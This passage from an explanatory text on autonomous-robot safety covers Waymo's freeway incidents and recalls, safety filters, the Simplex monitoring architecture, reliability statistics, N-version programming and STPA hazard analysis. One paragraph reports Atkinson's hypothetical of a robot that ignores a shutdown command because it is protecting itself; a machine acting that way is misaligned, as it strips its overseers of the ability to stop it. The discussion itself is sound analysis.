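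In November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get round highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department noted that these incidents came after the spring's restrictions and corrections. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, its second such halt of the year.

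Waymo filed two more recalls that month. They cover 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported on 23 November that the company was still working on a remedy. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view.

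These failures were unpredictable even though roadworks are common. Waymo's engineers surely expected their cars to meet closed lanes, and after April they knew that the cars might drive into them. If developers had set the priority of other hazards too high, that was an ordinary bug. But nobody could say in June whether the corrected software would recognise the next closure, with its own arrangement of cones, signs and lorries. A developer who corrects a wrong minus sign in a formula can be confident about every later calculation, but an improvement in recognition carries over to new scenes only as far as they resemble those used in training and testing.

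According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said the update was in place. Federal regulators are now examining whether the update failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) reports that the cars might also slow down for flooded lanes on faster roads without stopping.

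The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have "no script to handle" as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond. Growth alone would produce much of this pattern, because a larger fleet runs into rare situations sooner, just as it does rare bugs. If a situation comes up once in 10 million kilometres and each car drives 200 kilometres a day, a fleet of 100 cars meets it about every 500 days, and a fleet of 4,000 about every 12 or 13. The company therefore discovers its rare failures much faster, even though the cars haven't become worse and Waymo's overall crash statistics may even be improving. New cities also add situations that the old fleet would never have met.

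### Does autonomy create new kinds of fault?

Atkinson, who worked at a Florida research institute, argued in 2015 that intelligent, autonomous machines have kinds of fault that other automation doesn't. He assumed that such a machine must decide what to do in situations its designers have not described. Finding the best action would take an impossible amount of computing, so the machine has to settle for a good enough one, using shortcuts, limited time and incomplete information. He conjectured that having to work with limited computing resources is a main source of these faults.

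One of his examples is goal conflict. A planner can't check every way one goal might interfere with another, because the number of possibilities grows too fast, so it checks the likely ones and may miss the rest. A robot with a goal of protecting itself might then ignore a command to shut down. Another example is misdirected attention, in which a machine uses its limited computing power on the wrong thing. An attacker could also cause either fault.

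Waymo's account of the construction zones fits the idea of goal conflict well, since the software may have prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of a closed lane. The claim that such faults are new is weaker. Mars Pathfinder had no AI, but its tasks competed for processor time in 1997, and an ordinary program can contain two rules that conflict. Atkinson relies mainly on reasoning about algorithms and an analogy with human mental illness, and uses the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* as an illustration. His stronger point is that there are too many possible states for conventional testing to give much confidence, which the robot-arm results support.

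Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the failure scheme described earlier, goes further in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), arguing that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of an AI more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of such a system, that person could make the same decisions and so would be at least as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict all its decisions.

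The argument assumes that the system is more intelligent than the person predicting it and that predicting a decision is as hard as making it. Neither assumption holds in general for today's robots. The controller that drove the arm round the foil was not especially intelligent, and engineers could reproduce its path exactly by running a copy on the same recording. The only reason they couldn't do this in advance was that they didn't know the foil was coming. Robots can therefore be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to superior intelligence. Yampolskiy's conclusion is also limited to specific actions, and he accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than guessing.

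As the chess program suggests, people may not need to predict what a robot will do if they can guarantee that it will stay within acceptable limits. But Atkinson argued that "ill-informed efforts" to constrain autonomous systems from outside sacrifice their main strength, acting in ways that nobody can anticipate. His objection is fair for crude limits, since an arm that may move only along one approved path gains nothing from a learned controller. But a limit that excludes only collisions rules out routes that few owners would want, and leaves the controller free to find an unexpected route between the obstacles.

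### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, one of the three computer scientists who had analysed priority inversion years before Pathfinder, turned this reply into a design called Simplex, which he described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Simplex combines a complicated controller, which performs better but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers understand well enough to prove what it will do.

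A third component, the decision logic, monitors the machine's state. Engineers calculate in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The complicated controller operates the machine as long as it is well inside that set. If that controller's next command could take the machine out of the set, the decision logic switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

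The proof covers only the simple controller and the decision logic, so engineers don't have to predict what the complicated controller will do. That controller could be a neural network with billions of parameters, and they could replace it every week without redoing the proof. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight control software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

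Like a watchdog, the decision logic has to be independent of what it guards against. So does the simple controller, which cannot take over if both controllers depend on the same computer and that computer fails.

### A safety filter at a wall

A safety filter applies the same principle to individual commands. In each control cycle, the learned controller proposes a movement and the filter calculates where it would lead. If the result is inside the safe region, the filter passes the command on unchanged. If not, it substitutes a safe command, usually one as close as possible to the original.

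Suppose a robot is driving straight toward a wall. Let *d* be its distance from the wall, *v* its speed and *a* the rate at which its brakes can slow it. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so the safe region is

*d* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0

With *d* = 2 metres and *a* = 2 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 2 × 2), or about 2.8 metres per second. If the learned controller outputs a speed of 3.5, the filter lowers it to 2.8. The limit is 2 metres per second at 1 metre from the wall, and 1 metre per second at 25 centimetres.

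Full braking keeps the robot inside the region. Each centimetre it travels while braking reduces both its distance to the wall and its remaining stopping distance by a centimetre, so the left side of the inequality stays the same. If that side was zero or more when braking began, the robot stops at or before the wall. This holds regardless of why the learned controller commanded more speed, even if nobody can identify a reason.

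A real filter also has to allow for delay. If half a second can pass before the brakes take effect, the robot covers an extra 0.5*v* metres. The limit at 2 metres then falls from 2.8 to 2 metres a second, since the robot would travel 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking.

### When the guarantee fails

Even when the filter calculates correctly, the speed it allows is safe only if the numbers in its formula are accurate. If the sensor reports 2 metres when the wall is 1.5 metres away, the filter allows 2.8 metres a second, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 metres a second despite braking as hard as it can. If the sensor is accurate but a wet floor halves the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the robot hits the wall at 2 metres a second.

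Engineers can subtract a margin from *d* and assume weak braking to allow for errors up to a known size, but this doesn't help if the sensor misses the obstacle. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco misjudged where a person was or would go, and a filter that relied on the same estimates would have been wrong too. The filter therefore works better with a separate sensor, even a crude one.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot starts inside the safe region, but outside events can put it in an unsafe position. If someone steps out 1 metre ahead of a robot that is moving at 2.8 metres a second and needs 2 metres to stop, no command is certain to prevent a collision. If the person stands still, braking only reduces the speed of impact to 2 metres a second, while swerving might avoid them or might hit somebody else. The filter can then only choose the least harmful option, which requires the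 kind of judgement that a simple, checked component was supposed not to need.

Engineers can prevent some of these cases by assuming that people may move. If a person can walk toward the robot at 1.5 metres a second until it stops, the condition becomes

*d* − *v*²/(2*a*) − 1.5*v*/*a* ≥ 0

At 2 metres, the limit drops to about 1.7 metres a second, and at half a metre to about 0.56. Each such assumption makes the robot safer but slower, and if the assumptions are cautious enough, it cannot move at all. A robot 50 centimetres wide in a shop aisle 1.2 metres wide has 35 centimetres on each side, so a filter that requires half a metre of clearance keeps it out. In a crowd, the result is the freezing robot problem, this time because the filter rejects moves that the planner would have made. A robot can stay within its safe region and still be dangerous, for example if it blocks a fire exit because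 its filter rejects every movement.

A filter also needs a boundary that a simple component can calculate. Distance to a wall is one number, but whether a freeway lane is closed depends on cones, signs, flashing lights and a worker's arm signals. The Waymo cars' failure was partly a failure to recognise these cues, so a filter to keep them out of closed lanes would have needed the same uncertain recognition. A filter based on distance could have kept the cars from hitting the workers or their equipment, but not from entering the lane. Stopping might not have been safe either, because there was fast traffic behind.

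People can set a broad limit on a robot even when nobody can calculate a precise one. California's freeway ban keeps Waymo's driverless cars out of closed freeway lanes without requiring the cars to recognise cones or anyone to predict what the software will do, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.

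## Reliability engineering and what it can show

Reliability engineers estimate how often robots in a large group will fail, much as an insurer estimates how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. They rarely try to predict what one robot will do next, so their methods can work for a machine whose individual actions nobody can foresee, as long as its failures are regular enough to count.

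### Failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the time in operation. If 40 gearboxes run for 5,000 hours each and four of them break, the rate is 4 in 200,000 hours, or one in 50,000. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the inverse of the rate, here 50,000 hours. As long as the rate *λ* stays constant, the probability that a gearbox lasts *t* hours is

*R*(*t*) = exp(−*λt*)

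A gearbox therefore has an 84 percent chance of surviving a year of continuous running but only a 37 percent chance of reaching the mean time of 50,000 hours, so most gearboxes break before then. An MTBF also doesn't show when parts will wear out. A test of 1,000 new batteries might give an MTBF of 500,000 hours, or 57 years, even if every battery dies after five years, because none of them was old during the test.

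If a robot needs several parts to work, their failure rates add up. An arm with six of these gearboxes will have a gearbox failure about every 8,300 hours, or roughly once a year if it runs continuously. If its learned controller also gets stuck every 200 hours, buying gearboxes that last twice as long will hardly change how often the arm stops.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for weak points in a machine before anything breaks. They go through the machine part by part, write down how each part could fail and what would happen next, and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings and usually address the failures with the highest products first. The table applies this method to one joint of a robot arm and its controller, with invented ratings.

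| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Worn pads don't grip | Arm drops when the power goes off | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Encoder | Slips on its shaft and reads a few degrees off | Arm moves to the wrong place | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Gearbox | Wears and develops play | Tool is a few millimetres off | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
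| Joint controller | Freezes while applying torque | Arm keeps pushing | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Motor cable | Breaks after repeated bending | Joint stops and the brake engages | 3 | 6 | 1 | 18 |

The brake ranks first because nobody notices a worn one until the power fails. A simple remedy is to have the motor push against the closed brake every morning and check that the joint doesn't move. If this test lowers the difficulty-of-detection score from 8 to 2, the product of the scores falls to 54.

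Multiplying the ratings can also mislead. A worn gearbox and a frozen controller both score 72, but the gearbox spoils a weld, while the controller could cause the robot to crush somebody. It is safer to deal with every failure that has a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score.

FMEA works well for parts whose failures engineers know from experience, but much less well for a learned controller. The team could add a row for "takes an unexpected path toward a person" and give it a severity of 9, but they couldn't rate its frequency without knowing how often the arm will encounter something like the roll of foil. FMEA also considers one failure at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations, such as a worn brake and a frozen controller that would each be harmless alone.

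### Redundancy and shared causes

A redundant robot has a spare part that can take over when another fails. Suppose an arm has two channels, each with its own sensor and computer, and either can stop the arm when someone steps into its path. Each channel fails to stop the arm 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then

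0.05 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.95 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

or about 5 in a million, some 500 times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared causes. Adding a third channel with the same shared causes would barely change the result, while halving the share of common causes would halve it.

A shared power supply, a flooded cabinet or a wrong setting copied to both computers could make both fail at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers can prevent many shared physical failures by separating the parts. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, accept in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that it is reasonable to assume physical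 faults are independent if the parts have separate housings and power supplies and adequate electrical isolation and shielding.

Every copy of a program has the same bugs, so physically separating the copies doesn't protect against them. To avoid shared bugs, separate teams in N-version programming each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on a fraction *p* of inputs, the majority is wrong on a fraction 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion.

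### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss their work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

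Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

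Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The angle is 0 degrees if the other two points are on the same side and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides, and more than one student forgot the second case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Having the same teachers does not fully explain the shared faults, because they appeared in programs from both universities.

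Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that debugging may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment revealed its ambiguities. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The experiment does have limits, most of which the two researchers had acknowledged from the start. It covered a single problem, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little work experience. It showed that calculations that assume programs fail independently can greatly overestimate how much voting helps, but not that voting is useless.

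### The same experiment with AI programmers

Writing a program several times used to be expensive, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 language models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

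Of these 48 programs, 27 made no mistakes in a million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Programs often failed on the same cases even when they were written in different languages or by different companies' agents. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same cases.

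The most common mistake was again geometrical. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than needed. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, although a circle with a radius of 5 covers them.

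Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful. The averages exaggerate the benefit, though, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting is very good at overruling one bad program, but nearly a third of the groups still failed on some cases, mostly because two of their three programs shared a mistake.

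The result is a reason for caution among robot makers who plan to have one AI model check another, because two networks trained on much the same images may both miss a person in shade.

Redundant programs are also more useful when the machine has a safe state, because then they only have to detect a disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. A factory arm can similarly stop, but a drone in flight still needs a way to choose which program to use for landing.

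### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot has completed *n* trials without a failure. If it really fails on a fraction *F* of trials, the probability of such a run is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *F* gives

*F* ≈ 3/*n*

After a robot arm completes 3,000 lifts without a drop, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that it drops at most one object in 1,000. This limit is called the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the arm would complete 3,000 lifts without a drop less than one time in 20.

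In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that driverless cars are no deadlier than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take about 12.5 years with 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

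Proving a stronger claim takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a fleet's true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to give a good chance of proving the difference. Proving the same improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. They conclude that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling cars, and would need other methods such as simulation, as well as pilot projects and rules that regulators can revise.

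### Failure rates too low to test

Some machines have to be much more reliable than cars. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, a typical requirement for equipment on which lives depend. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear in a test of one copy, and 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies at once.

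Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Each bug that testers find tends to cause failures less often than the one before, and some engineers use this trend to predict the reliability of the corrected program. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and found that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

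Engineers also cannot combine several less reliable programs and multiply their failure rates, because testing cannot practically show that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no shared failure, so the programs would seem independent. Three such programs with a majority vote would then appear to fail about three times in 10 billion hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times as high.

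Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how likely a system with a failure-free record is to keep working. If we start with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. It therefore has a 50 percent chance of running for as long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving the next million. Expecting much better odds requires strong evidence from before the test, such as a proof or a long record with similar machines, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support the most extreme reliability requirements.

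These arguments show that a system's reliability is hard to know beforehand, not that the system is unsafe. An airliner's software may well be as reliable as its makers hope. But Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are extremely improbable "are so often wrong".

The problem could soon matter for home robots. A million humanoids each working two hours a day would run for 730 million hours a year. Keeping serious injuries to one a year would require a rate of about 1.4 per billion hours, which no manufacturer could demonstrate by testing before the robots went on sale. Human drivers set a much easier standard, since 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 deaths per billion hours at 25 miles an hour.

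### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. The company publishes its own comparison with human drivers in five metropolitan areas. The counts below are calculated from its mileage, crash rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
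|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | About 182 | About 1,023 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | About 80 | About 437 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It also raised the human injury figure because, by a national estimate, 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the difference would still be about 74 percent.

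Waymo's researchers published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company lets anyone download the data. But the human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the figures don't show how the cars compare with a sober and attentive driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate this. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised another limit, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

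The comparison also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash, so a robot can have an excellent injury record and still fail in ways that give cities good reason to complain. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison there, so its figures are little help in judging the cases where its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. The cars that blocked San Francisco's streets during the blackout would appear in the figures only if they had been involved in a crash.

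The best outside check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and trivial incidents, then judged which of the remaining crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

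In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where they had not yet driven far. The study is not fully independent, since IIHS had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on companies' own crash reports. Its researchers also decided case by case what counted as reportable. Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer among its "safety research partners". IIHS criticised the federal reporting system, which doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage, and said that the data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Only Waymo provided its mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its competitors.

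### Why injuries come before deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At the US average that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause roughly three deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no more deadly than human drivers. One or two deaths would be consistent with cars that are safer than people, equally safe or somewhat more dangerous. For injuries, the comparison is between 182 crashes and more than 1,000, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

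There are reasonable grounds to expect fewer deaths too. Fatal crashes often involve speeding, drink or distraction, which driverless cars should largely avoid, and the serious-injury figure already includes any deaths. However, that figure is based on only about three crashes, and driverless cars may kill people in different ways from human drivers. For example, a rare fault that sends a car into floodwater would hardly affect the injury rate until someone drowned. The evidence is strong enough to say that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they operate, but on deaths it is encouraging but inconclusive.

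### Four assumptions

These calculations all assume that failures recur at a stable rate, that their causes are largely independent, that the tests resemble actual use, and that people can recognise a failure when it happens. All four assumptions usually hold for gearboxes, but often at least one fails for learned controllers.

Average failure rates are misleading when many robots fail together from a common cause. At least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on one evening. If those were the fleet's only failures in a year, the average would be one every three or four days, and a manager relying on it might hire a single technician. The technician would have nothing to do for most of the year and would then face 100 stranded cars at once.

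A test whose mix of situations differs from real use gives the wrong failure rate even if every measurement is correct. Suppose an arm fails on 0.1 percent of ordinary objects and 20 percent of shiny ones. In a test where 1 percent of the objects are shiny, it fails 0.3 percent of the time. In a warehouse where 10 percent are shiny, the same arm fails 2.1 percent of the time, seven times as often. Engineers can correct for this only if they know that shininess matters and how many shiny objects the warehouse handles.

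Undetected failures make a robot look more reliable than it is. If an arm's monitor detects only one drop in ten, 3,000 lifts without an alarm show that the arm drops at most one object in 100, not one in 1,000. Knight and Leveson could find every wrong answer by comparing it with a reference program's, but no such reference exists for a task like tidying a kitchen. Some engineers have proposed running two programs on the same cases and accepting any answer they agree on. This saves a lot of checking, but it would have accepted the wrong answers in that experiment whenever two programs made the same mistake about circles.

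### When an update changes the robot under test

The assumption of a stable failure rate is the hardest one to justify for a robot that receives regular software updates. Suppose an arm has made 3,000 lifts without a drop when its developers install a new version. Strictly speaking, none of those lifts tested the new program, so the count goes back to zero. If the developers release an update every 500 lifts, they can never claim a drop rate below about one in 167 lifts on this basis, even after years without a drop.

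That is too strict for some updates. If the developers change only the colour of a warning on the screen, and can show that the code that moves the arm is identical, the old record still applies. They can't make this argument after retraining a learned controller, because training on new examples can change its response to old ones. They can replay recordings of earlier lifts through the new version and check whether its commands differ. But once the new version commands a different movement, the rest of the recording doesn't show what the arm's cameras would have seen.

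Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Strigini points this out while defending their reasoning, in an exchange quoted by Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's cars have changed many times. The company combines the miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. Its 82 percent figure is therefore an average across versions, weighted toward recent ones because the fleet has grown. This makes it good evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about the latest version.

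Waymo says it uses other methods to approve each new version. Once a version is on the road, analysts can detect a bad update from crash statistics, but this takes longer for rarer kinds of crash. Suppose the fleet drives 5 million miles a week and an update doubles its rate of injury crashes. Analysts would need roughly 12 million miles of driving to have a good chance of noticing. That would take two to three weeks, during which the update would cause about eight additional injury crashes. If the update doubled only the rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, they would need about 730 million miles. This would take nearly three years, and Waymo would have replaced the software long before then.

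## Safety and security engineering beyond reliability

Waymo's crash record measures safety directly because it counts injuries. Most reliability figures instead measure how often a machine does what its specification requires. The driverless forklift was meeting its specification when it killed a man, so a machine can be reliable and still be unsafe.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

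Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, thinks engineers routinely confuse the two properties. The argument of Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions.
2. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss.
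3. Requirements can permit harmful behaviour, and parts that each meet their own requirements can do harm together. An accident therefore doesn't need a failure.
4. Designers can make a machine stop harmlessly when a part fails. A failure therefore doesn't need to cause an accident.
5. Greater reliability doesn't guarantee greater safety, and sometimes reduces it.

Her main evidence for the third premise is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs signalled touchdown to the software, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, but the software's requirements omitted it. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the software treated the noise as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

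A hospital robot that delivers meals on time on 9,999 trips out of 10,000 would be reliable but unsafe if it pushed swing doors open at full speed because nobody wrote a requirement about people standing behind them. By contrast, a robot lawnmower whose program crashes five times a day is unreliable but safe if every crash cuts the power to the blade.

Leveson illustrates the last premise with a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure when it does. Similarly, a delivery robot that keeps going after losing a camera will complete more deliveries than one that stops, but at greater risk to pedestrians.

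This dispute is partly about words. Under the 2004 taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, the lander did fail, because it didn't do what people needed. Someone could also make safety part of reliability by adding "injures nobody" to every specification. That would fix the definition, but the usual calculation, which combines the failure rates of the parts, still wouldn't account for the lander's failure, because neither its legs nor its software failed.

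In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she explains that confusing reliability with safety once did little harm because engineers could test simple electromechanical machines exhaustively and remove the design errors. The remaining causes of accidents were broken parts and operators' mistakes. Engineers can't test software that thoroughly.

### Safety functions still have to work

Brakes, scanners and stop buttons protect people only if they are reliable. Suppose workers step into a robot arm's path 1,000 times a year and a scanner has to stop the arm each time. A scanner that misses one person in 1,000 will fail to stop the arm about once a year, while one that misses one in a million will fail about once in 1,000 years. The international standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025) therefore has sections on how well safety functions must perform and on detecting faults in them.

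This reply is right, and it limits what "unreliable but safe" can mean. The lawnmower is safe only because one small part, the switch that cuts the power, is very reliable. But a reliable safety function can still do the wrong thing. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. An interlock kept its thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, from working until switches detected weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches didn't activate. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop faster, which drove the plane forward into an embankment. The interlock had worked as designed, so making it more reliable would not have helped.

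### Four ways to get one command wrong

The handbook explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding such problems. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the machine and what information comes back. Then they consider four ways each command could be dangerous. Here is the method applied to the command "move arm" in the warehouse from earlier.

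| What goes wrong with "move arm" | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be | A worker is reaching in for a jammed tote | The arm hits her |
| Not given when needed | The arm is blocking the conveyor as the next tote arrives | The tote falls on someone |
| Given too early or too late | The gripper hasn't closed yet | The arm drops its load |
| Applied too long or stopped too soon | The tote has reached the shelf but the arm keeps pushing | The shelf tips over |

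For each entry, the analysts ask why the controller might do this. The jammed tote, for example, may hide the worker from the camera. The detector correctly reports no person in view, and the controller treats this as proof that nobody is there. A team using an FMEA table would not find this accident, because the table starts from failed parts, such as worn brakes and slipping encoders, and here no part has failed.

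A second camera on the same mount wouldn't help, since the tote would block its view too. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) advises designers to remove hazards where they can and not rely on redundancy. Here, they could put a hatch on the far side of the conveyor so that nobody has to reach under the arm.

STPA treats people as part of the system. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a heavy arm on a mobile base. The base drives by itself between tasks, stands still while a worker guides the arm to pick something up, and follows the worker sideways during drilling. The hazards listed include the robot moving during picking. A worker who thinks the base is in its stationary mode could step sideways and bring the whole machine along. Every part would be working as designed, but the worker would be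 wrong about which mode the base was in.

Evidence that STPA beats older methods is mixed. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. But when Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both STPA and FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, each method found hazards that the other missed. Of the 22 hazards STPA found, 11 had no match in the FMEA results, and 8 of the 21 FMEA hazards had no match in the STPA results. Both methods found many software hazards, but only STPA found component-interaction hazards that the other method missed.

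Sulaman and colleagues studied one system with few data points and didn't intend a statistical comparison. Their results still show that STPA doesn't always find every hazard, so a robot maker has good reason to use both methods. STPA also has no step for ranking hazards, so a company with 300 dangerous commands has to decide for itself which to deal with first. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023) finds that precise vocabulary matters and discusses how analysts can gain confidence in their results.

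Engineers can use STPA to identify when a "move arm" command would be dangerous, but not to predict whether a learned controller will issue it under those conditions. They can still turn some of those conditions into rules for a safety filter.

### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the risk of accidents in which nothing has broken. It deals with the "functional insufficiencies" that Koopman distinguished from bugs, and with foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to be driving well on its own. A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a car's electronics.

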